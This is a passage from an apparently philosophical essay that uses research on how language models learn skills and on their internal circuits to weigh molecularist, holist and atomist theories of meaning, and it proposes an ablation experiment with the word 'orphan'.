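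In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models on 53 simple tasks and 38 that depend on simple ones because they combine them. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts letters into capitals, and the combined task turns "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed mark, such as 80%. Models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its components. They learned it before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3. All three involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences, which may have made it harder than finding the first letter of one word.

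The fixed mark alone could produce much of this order. Suppose a model gets "running" and capitals right 85% of the time each. If the errors are independent, it will get both right only 72% of the time, so it passes the simple tasks and fails the combined one, even if learning the simple tasks didn't help it learn the combined one. The agreement between models also fell to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score. They stress that the dependence is in the design of the tasks. A model might produce "RUNNING" without going through "running".

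### Skills that outlast their components

A skill can depend on another skill without depending on any particular part of the network. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. The ability to give a war an end date later than its start date, which uses these heads, appeared immediately afterwards. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models' improvement at identifying indirect objects.

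Some heads later performed their functions more weakly or stopped, and other heads took over. The models still went through the same general steps, and their performance hardly fell. So the indirect-object task needs some component that copies names, but different heads can do this at different times.

A model can also learn the steps of one procedure at different times. According to *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a model learns to copy the repeated name in the indirect-object task before it has a strong mechanism for suppressing that name, and for a while it does worse than chance. This order makes sense because there is little to suppress until the model has started copying.

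*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks features instead of heads. It uses a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints, which shows when each feature appears or fades. Early features tended to detect particular tokens, and later ones responded to more abstract groups. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off, so a model can change how it does a task without becoming more accurate.

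### Frequent and easy things come first

Learning order provides half of the evidence Dummett needs. If a model masters A while it still can't do B, then A doesn't require B, so the two aren't mutually dependent. But the order doesn't show that B requires A. A model may learn "cat" before "koala" just because "cat" is more common.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 500 problems that were not designed to depend on one another. For each problem, a network had to determine whether the number of 1s at three particular places in a string of 100 digits was odd or even. The first problem was the most common, appearing about 25 times as often as the tenth. On each problem, the networks made no progress for a while and then improved suddenly, and they learned the problems roughly in order of frequency. Someone who saw only the results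 might have concluded that the later skills were built on the earlier ones.

The paper suggests that language models may learn many separate skills in this way, but notes that a hierarchy of dependent skills might describe them better. Frequency matters in language models too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. Ease also matters. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), models learned to predict tokens that need only a few preceding words before they learned to predict tokens that need a long passage. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether frequency or complexity explains the order they found.

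### Does practising one skill speed up another?

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it!*, tested for prerequisites by changing which skills a model was trained on. They count one skill as a prerequisite for another if training on both together reduces the data the model needs to learn the second.

In one experiment, a model read clues like "a = 1, b = not a, c = b" and had to give the value of one letter. The model reached a target error on the third letter in the chain in 35.9% fewer steps when it trained on an equal mix of questions about the first three letters than when it trained on the third alone. Since only a third of the mix was about the third letter, the model needed about a fifth as many questions about that letter.

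This looks like the effect of a prerequisite, but other results don't follow the chain of reasoning. Practice on the second letter helped with the fourth, while practice on the third made almost no difference, although the fourth is defined in terms of the third. When the clues defined two letters separately in terms of the same earlier letter, practice on either helped with the other. In addition problems, practising the tens digit as well cut the steps needed to learn the ones digit by 32%, even though the ones digit can be worked out without the tens digit. If anything, the tens digit depends on the ones digit, because of carrying.

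Learning one skill can therefore speed up learning another without being required for it, perhaps because the two have a similar format. Two skills can also help each other, whereas Dummett's ordering needs a relation that mostly runs one way.

### Blocking the earlier skill

A stronger test is to prevent a model from learning the earlier skill and see whether the later one still develops. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, did this with another set of odd-or-even problems. Four small problems each covered four places in a string, and one large problem covered all sixteen. When they trained 40 networks on all five problems, the networks learned the small ones first, and 27 later learned the large one. When they trained 40 networks on the large problem alone, none learned it within the same limit of two billion examples.

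The networks probably used the small answers to get the large one. For instance, if two of the four counts are odd, the total is even. The order of learning shows that the small problems don't require the large one, and the blocking shows that the large problem depends on the small ones, at least for a network with limited training. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how often real tasks behave like this.

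Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues ran a similar test on language in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, some of its attention heads suddenly began to link words to others they were grammatically related to. To predict "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, for example, the model might attend to "builds" and "ugly". Its scores on a grammar test rose sharply soon afterwards.

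The researchers then trained models with a penalty for this kind of attention. When the penalty applied throughout training, neither sudden change clearly occurred. After 100,000 steps, these models chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary models. Guessing would give 50%, so they kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. Much of what the test measures therefore doesn't require this attention. Because the penalty was still in force at that point, the result doesn't separate what a model needs for learning grammar from what it needs for using it.

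Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps did no harm, and the model's grammar score was 75%. When the researchers kept the penalty for much longer, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never happened, even after they lifted it.

The importance of this attention would have been easy to miss without these experiments. Among 25 fully trained models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training text, those with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar.

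Researchers can also supply an earlier step instead of blocking it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), forcing first-layer heads to attend to the previous token from the start of training mostly had little effect on when the induction ability appeared, and forcing all of them to do so slowed it down. The finished circuit needs this step, but its absence doesn't seem to be what delays the ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a design change that did help. It let one-layer models learn from earlier examples in a text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models gained this ability sooner.

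Models can also learn a skill without the examples that teach it most directly. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and models still learned the pattern from related phrases. *Under the Influence* (2026) questions whether such results reflect real generalisation.

These experiments all concern grammar, patterns or puzzles, but Dummett's ordering concerns what people must already understand in order to understand particular expressions. To test his own example, researchers could train one model on text that never describes an act as vindictive and another on text that never describes a person that way. He would expect the first model to have trouble with the word "vindictive" when it is applied to people, and the second to have no trouble with it when it is applied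 to acts. The researchers would also have to remove the same number of examples from each text, since otherwise a difference between the models might only reflect how often the word appeared in training.

### Can a holistic language be learned in stages?

Jönsson used a formal system to answer Dummett's claim that nobody could learn a holistic language gradually. Language models are a real case of gradual learning in which very little stays fixed. Ordinary training adjusts nearly all of a network's weights at every step, yet the network masters some skills long before others.

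A language model usually starts learning one skill before it has finished learning another. The GPT-2 models that Evanson and colleagues trained improved on 95% of the tests within the first 300 steps, including tests they mastered late. Suppose that accuracy on two skills starts at 50%, then rises every thousand steps by 2 points on one and 1 point on the other. With a pass mark of 80%, the model passes the first test after 15,000 steps and the second after 30,000. It seems to learn the skills in two stages, although it was learning both from the start. A holist who says that children partly understand many sentences before they fully understand any would expect this overlap. But the sudden changes in BERT show that some skills start late, so learning isn't always parallel.

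The models that Tigges and colleagues studied mostly kept their early skills even as the attention heads responsible for them changed. This counts against the worry that, in a holistic system, learning anything new would disturb everything learned before.

However, a network that changes all its weights together may end up with meanings that don't all depend on one another. Training on biology can alter weights throughout a model even if the meanings of "squirrel" and "unless" remain independent of each other. A molecularist can therefore say that models learn in stages because the language they learn isn't holistic.

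The premise that a holistic language can't be learned in stages could rest on either of two ideas. The first is that a learner can't master anything early when every lesson changes the whole system, and language models are a counterexample to this. The second is that understanding one sentence requires complete mastery of all the others. This makes the premise true by definition, so training a network can't refute it. A holist can drop that requirement by allowing understanding to come in degrees, and the parallel improvement in GPT-2 shows that a learner's abilities can grow by degrees.

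## Can a network's causal structure show what fixes meaning?

Suppose researchers had a circuit for every inference a model makes with "kill". They would know what causes the model to use the word as it does, but molecularists and holists disagree about what fixes the word's meaning. An argument from causes to meaning would have to run something like this:

1. A few parts of the model cause it to use "kill" as it does.
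2. Those parts carry out a few inferences, such as the one from "killed" to "dead".
3. The inferences that cause a model to use a word as it does fix what the word means.
4. So a few inferences fix what "kill" means.

Experiments on networks can support the first two steps but not the third, which is a claim about what meaning is. The third step also assumes that a model's words mean something, which some philosophers deny. If they are right, the third step has nothing to explain. The rest of the discussion assumes, for the sake of argument, that the words have meanings.

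Even so, the third step counts too many inferences as part of meaning. An inference can affect how a model uses a word without being part of what the word means, just as a baker causes a cake to exist without being one of its ingredients. In a detective story, the inference from "Holmes killed Sikes" to "the police will want to question Holmes" may strongly affect what the model writes next, but molecularists don't want to count it as part of meaning. They need a narrower premise that picks out some of the causes and gives a reason for ignoring the others.

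### Where does a circuit stop?

A narrower premise is that only inferences with a large effect fix meaning. Someone then has to decide how large the effect must be, which brings back the problem of separating the inferences that fix meaning from the rest.

Researchers face the same problem whenever they choose a cut-off for which connections belong to a circuit. Hanna and colleagues include connections that work against the right answer, because they want a complete account of how the model does the task. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, give priority to connections with strong positive scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a program to discard cut-offs that lost too much accuracy or gave circuits of an unexpected size, then had a person choose among the rest.

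These are sensible ways to get a useful circuit, but they don't discover where the circuit really ends. A high faithfulness score also doesn't guarantee that the circuit contains the right connections. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found for the same task. The score sometimes ranked a circuit above one that did better on examples held back from the search.

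A molecularist thinks that the inference to "frustrated" contributes nothing to the meaning of "bachelor", whereas the connections outside a circuit usually contribute something, and together they can contribute a lot. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured how many of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections the indirect-object task needs after some further training of the model. A circuit of 1,000 connections was enough for 85% faithfulness, but 90% took 4,000 and 95% took 16,000, about half the network.

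Treating circuits as inferences raises a further difficulty. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement in sentences built on different patterns. The circuits fell into two groups according to the pattern, with almost no overlap between the groups. If a model likewise used separate circuits for "Holmes killed Sikes" and "Sikes is the man Holmes killed", few philosophers would say that it was making two different inferences to "Sikes is dead". A list of meaning-constitutive inferences therefore can't simply be a list of circuits.

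### Would a sharp drop be a principled line?

The choice of cut-off would matter less if there were a large gap between the strong effects and the weak ones. Suppose researchers measured how much each of a word's inferences affects the word's other uses, and got 10, 9, 8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Any cut-off between 0.3 and 8 would select the same three inferences. If each effect were instead four-fifths of the one before (10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on), even a small change in the cut-off could change which inferences are selected.

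A rough line between the assumptions that define a term and those that don't may be good enough for some purposes. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) sorts people's assumptions about atoms into those that definitely help to define "atom", those that definitely don't, and those that perhaps do. The definite ones might be that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that the kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. The assumption that atoms have nuclei falls in the "perhaps" group. The definite assumptions pick out a single kind of thing, and that kind also fits the assumption about nuclei. So "atom" refers to the same things wherever we draw the line, and we don't need to draw it more exactly.

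Sometimes it matters exactly what a word's definition includes. If the definition of "belief" requires beliefs to be separate causes inside the head, then discovering that the brain works like a neural network with no such separate parts would show that nobody has beliefs. Otherwise, it would show only that we were wrong about what beliefs are like. Papineau thinks there is no definite answer in this case.

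A gap in effect sizes could make a molecularist's line easier to place in the same way, but gaps depend partly on how researchers measure effects. *Through the Looking Glass* counts the neurons and attention channels behind single predictions. Some of these raise the score of the predicted word and others lower it. If we add up the sizes of their contributions regardless of direction, one prediction rests on between 3,000 and 200,000 components, depending on the model. If we instead subtract the contributions against the word from those in its favour, the number falls to dozens. Measured this second way, 53 components carry 90% of a typical prediction in the paper's main model. Removing 13 is enough to destroy the prediction, and 8 can produce it on their own. All of these are reasonable ways to count, and a molecularist would have to say which one is relevant to meaning.

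Gaps also depend on training. Elimadi trained a second copy of GPT-2 small to predict well despite small disturbances to the numbers representing each token. It chose the right name 99.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the ordinary copy, but needed only 2,000 connections to reach 95% faithfulness, compared with 16,000. A line drawn where effects drop would therefore fall in different places in two models that do the task almost equally well, and it would be odd to conclude that names have a more limited kind of meaning in one of them.

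Even a wide, stable gap between large and small effects wouldn't explain why the large ones belong to meaning. The link between "Texas" and "Austin" might have a large effect on a model's answers just because people often ask about capitals. A theory of meaning on which the size of an effect is relevant would give a principled reason to draw the line at the gap.

### Can the localists' criteria supply the premise?

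Horwich's criterion for picking out the inferences that fix a word's meaning is the easiest to apply to a network, because it selects the regularity that explains the word's other uses. Researchers could look for a mechanism that operates whenever a model uses "bachelor", change it, and see whether the model's answers about weddings, tax forms and lonely friends change as the regularity predicts. If they did, Horwich's theory would imply the third step of the argument for that word.

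It is less clear that words have such regularities. *Reflections on Meaning*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a later book by Horwich, discusses his view that the basic regularity for "red" is a tendency to accept "That is red" in response to the kind of visual experience that a clearly red surface normally produces. The reviewer asks how this could explain calling an object red in the dark, or saying that a stolen car is red after the thieves have painted it green. Such cases make the reviewer doubt that any use is the core one, especially if Quine is right that no sharp boundary separates meaning from background information. *Horwich on Meaning and Use* argues more generally that the properties Horwich appeals to don't explain how people use words.

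Language models make the example harder still, because a model that has learned only from text has no visual experience, so the regularity for "red" can't explain its use of the word. A follower of Horwich could say that the model defers to people who can see, as a blind speaker might. But then the regularity that fixes the meaning is in other people's heads, and studying the model's weights won't reveal it.

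Devitt's criterion has this consequence for many more words, because it makes meaning depend partly on causal links to the world. Devitt mentions that a theory might use historical links, reliable links, or links that depend on what something is for. Suppose people on two planets call the liquid in their seas "water", but the liquids are different. If they happened to write the same texts, a network trained on each planet's texts could end up with the same weights. Every ablation would then have the same result in both networks, but on a historical theory "water" could still refer to a different liquid in each.

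Chalmers makes the related point that inference connects one mental state to another, whereas the truth of a belief also depends on how the mind is connected to the world. We could often swap what two symbols stand for without changing any inference. For example, a model in which "left" stood for right and "right" for left could still infer "The plate is right of the cup" from "The cup is left of the plate." Chalmers's two-tier theory avoids this problem by starting with perceptual concepts, but a model without perception would need some other starting point.

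### Which inferences are correct?

Some philosophers who tie meaning to inference would reject the third step for another reason. Robert Brandom holds that a sentence's meaning depends on which inferences it is proper to make with it, not on which ones someone happens to make. A circuit shows how a model gets from "killed" to "dead", but not that the model ought to make this inference, or that it would be mistaken to conclude that Sikes was tall.

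Saul Kripke's discussion of rules shows why the difference matters. Suppose a person has added many numbers, but none above a certain limit. Everything she has done fits addition, but it also fits a rule that gives the same results up to the limit and different ones beyond it. Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant addition. Her dispositions don't seem to settle the question, because people are disposed to make mistakes and some sums are too long for anyone to be disposed to answer.

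Finding features that do addition inside a network, like those in Claude, would not be enough to answer Kripke. Suppose that a model's answers go wrong for numbers with more than twelve digits. A complete causal map would explain each wrong answer, but it would fit both the claim that the model is adding badly and the claim that it is following a different rule perfectly. To call the answers mistakes, we need a standard from outside the map. For Brandom, that standard comes from a practice in which speakers hold one another to what they have said.

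Horwich replies that meaning isn't a matter of what anyone ought to do. He agrees that people ought to accept "Dogs bark" only if dogs bark, but he explains this by the usefulness of true beliefs. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this explanation presupposes people who have and understand beliefs, and who are therefore already subject to the norms he wants to explain.

If Horwich is right about this, a causal map can be direct evidence about meaning. But if Brandom is right, the map can show only whether a model reliably follows the community's rules for "kill" and whether it does so in a few steps or many, because the rules would be the same even if the model followed none of them.

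### Other readings of the Texas circuit

A molecularist can read Claude's route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" as a small part of the inferential role of "Texas", but her opponents can accept every measurement and still describe the route differently.

An atomist can say that the "Texas" features represent Texas because they respond to mentions of Texas, and that the step from "Dallas" is one way the model detects such a mention. The philosopher Louise Antony described a position of this kind in 1993 and called it "weak sociabilism". On this view, some properties, such as being a democracy, can't be recognised by sight or sound, so only something capable of inference could come to respond to democracies and nothing else. Nobody could therefore have the concept of a democracy without having other concepts, but its content is still just democracy, whichever other concepts a person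 uses to detect it. A political scientist who looks at election laws and a journalist who looks at who goes to prison could have exactly the same concept.

This makes atomism hard to test by ablation. Suppose researchers cut the links leading to a "democracy" feature and it stopped responding to democracies. Antony's atomist would expect that result, while a molecularist might take it to show that the links were part of the meaning. According to *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020), atomism is basically a defensive position, which people hold because they think the alternatives fail. If so, evidence that inference explains a network's behaviour won't persuade an atomist unless it also answers the objections to those alternatives.

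Global holists can treat the circuit as a convenient approximation. The diagram for Dallas leaves out most of what happened in the model, and Elimadi's figures show how much of a network can be needed to account for what a circuit omits. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, replies to Fodor and Lepore that holism has the problems they describe in principle but can avoid them in practice. A holist of this sort would expect small circuits to be good enough for most purposes but to fail somewhere, so a cluster with no links at all to the rest of the network would be evidence against this view.

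A sceptic denies that there is any fact about which of these readings is correct. Salis (2025), in *Model-Based Semantics*, argues that theories of meaning are models in the scientific sense, simplified descriptions that people build for a purpose. One theory explains sentences by the conditions that make them true, and another by the inferences people make with them. Both work well, though they give different accounts of what meaning consists of. Salis concludes that the properties supposed to constitute meaning are "in the model" and not "in the world". Speakers still mean things by what they say, and how they use words limits which models are any good.

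Salis's view is about theories of meaning in general, but it extends naturally to the question of which inferences count. One of his examples is a model of "dog" that contains two inferences, from "X is a dog" to "X barks" and to "X is a mammal". We can add more inferences to make the model more detailed. On a sceptical view, there is no correct answer to which of them *really* constitute the meaning, just as there is no correct number of streets to include on a map.

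It is rather hasty to infer from the success of rival theories that there is no fact of the matter. Two incompatible models can both predict something well because each captures part of it. A truth-based theory and an inference-based theory of "dog" might each capture part of its meaning, particularly if Devitt is right that words have more than one meaning. Still, the choice of cut-off in a circuit does look like the kind of decision Salis describes, since researchers make it to suit their purposes.

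### An experiment with "orphan"

An experiment could favour some of these readings over others if we grant Horwich's assumption that whatever fixes a word's meaning also explains its other uses. Researchers would change one inference that a model makes with a word and measure what else changed. "Orphan" would be a better word to test than "bachelor", which philosophers have discussed so often that a model may have learned their opinions about it.

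Most models will infer from "Mary is an orphan" that her parents are dead, and some may infer that she is lonely. Researchers could make perhaps fifty copies of a model and change a different inference in each. One copy would learn that orphans' parents are usually alive, and another that orphans are usually cheerful. The changes should be equally strong. For instance, each could lower the probability of the original conclusion from 90% to 10%.

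The researchers would then give every copy the same questions, of three kinds:

- other questions about orphans, such as whether Mary needs a guardian or could visit her mother
- questions about related words, such as "parent", "guardian" and "adopted"
- questions about unrelated words that are equally common, such as "acorn"

| View | Other uses of "orphan" | Related words | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
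| Molecularism | A few of the changes have large effects, and the rest have almost none | Only those that depend on "orphan" change | No change |
| Local holism | Many of the changes have effects | Most change along with "orphan" | Little or no change |
| Global holism | Every change has some effect | All change | Small changes that add up |

Atomism makes no clear prediction about these effects, because it allows a word's inferences to influence one another in any way, but it does make one about detection. Suppose the copy that thinks orphans' parents are alive can no longer tell from a story who is an orphan, and researchers give it another way to tell, such as a register of names. An atomist would expect "orphan" to have its old meaning as soon as the model applied it to the right children again. A molecularist would say the word now means something else and happens to apply to the same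 children. They could agree about every answer the model gave, so the experiment wouldn't decide between them.

How researchers make the changes matters. *Through the Looking Glass* describes a very narrow method, which adds a new association through one spare neuron. It moved the chosen word from 578th place in the model's predictions to first, and raised the model's error on other text by only 0.25%. But a new link of this kind might leave everything else alone because nothing else in the model uses it. In that case, the effect would look local whichever view was true. Training models from the start on text in which the inference is different would be a better test, though it would take much more compute. Since the effects of unlearning depend heavily on the method, researchers should use several methods and trust only the results that all of them produce.

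They would also need copies with an equally strong change to some unrelated inference, such as one about lighthouses, to measure how much "acorn" changes after any interference with the weights. Only changes beyond that amount would support global holism. One inference might compensate for a change to another, as backup heads do, so the researchers should also change some inferences in pairs.

Papineau suggests a simpler test for people, which researchers could add. They would ask speakers what they would say if one of their assumptions turned out to be false. If everyone we call an orphan turned out to have living parents, we might say that there were no orphans after all. If they all turned out to be cheerful, we would say that we had been wrong about orphans. Papineau takes the first kind of answer as evidence that an assumption helps to define the word. If altering the inferences that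 people pick out in this way also did the most to change a model's other uses of "orphan", a molecularist would have two independent reasons to think that those inferences help to define the word. A sceptic would expect the two sets of inferences to differ, and the model's set to change with each new way of measuring the effects.
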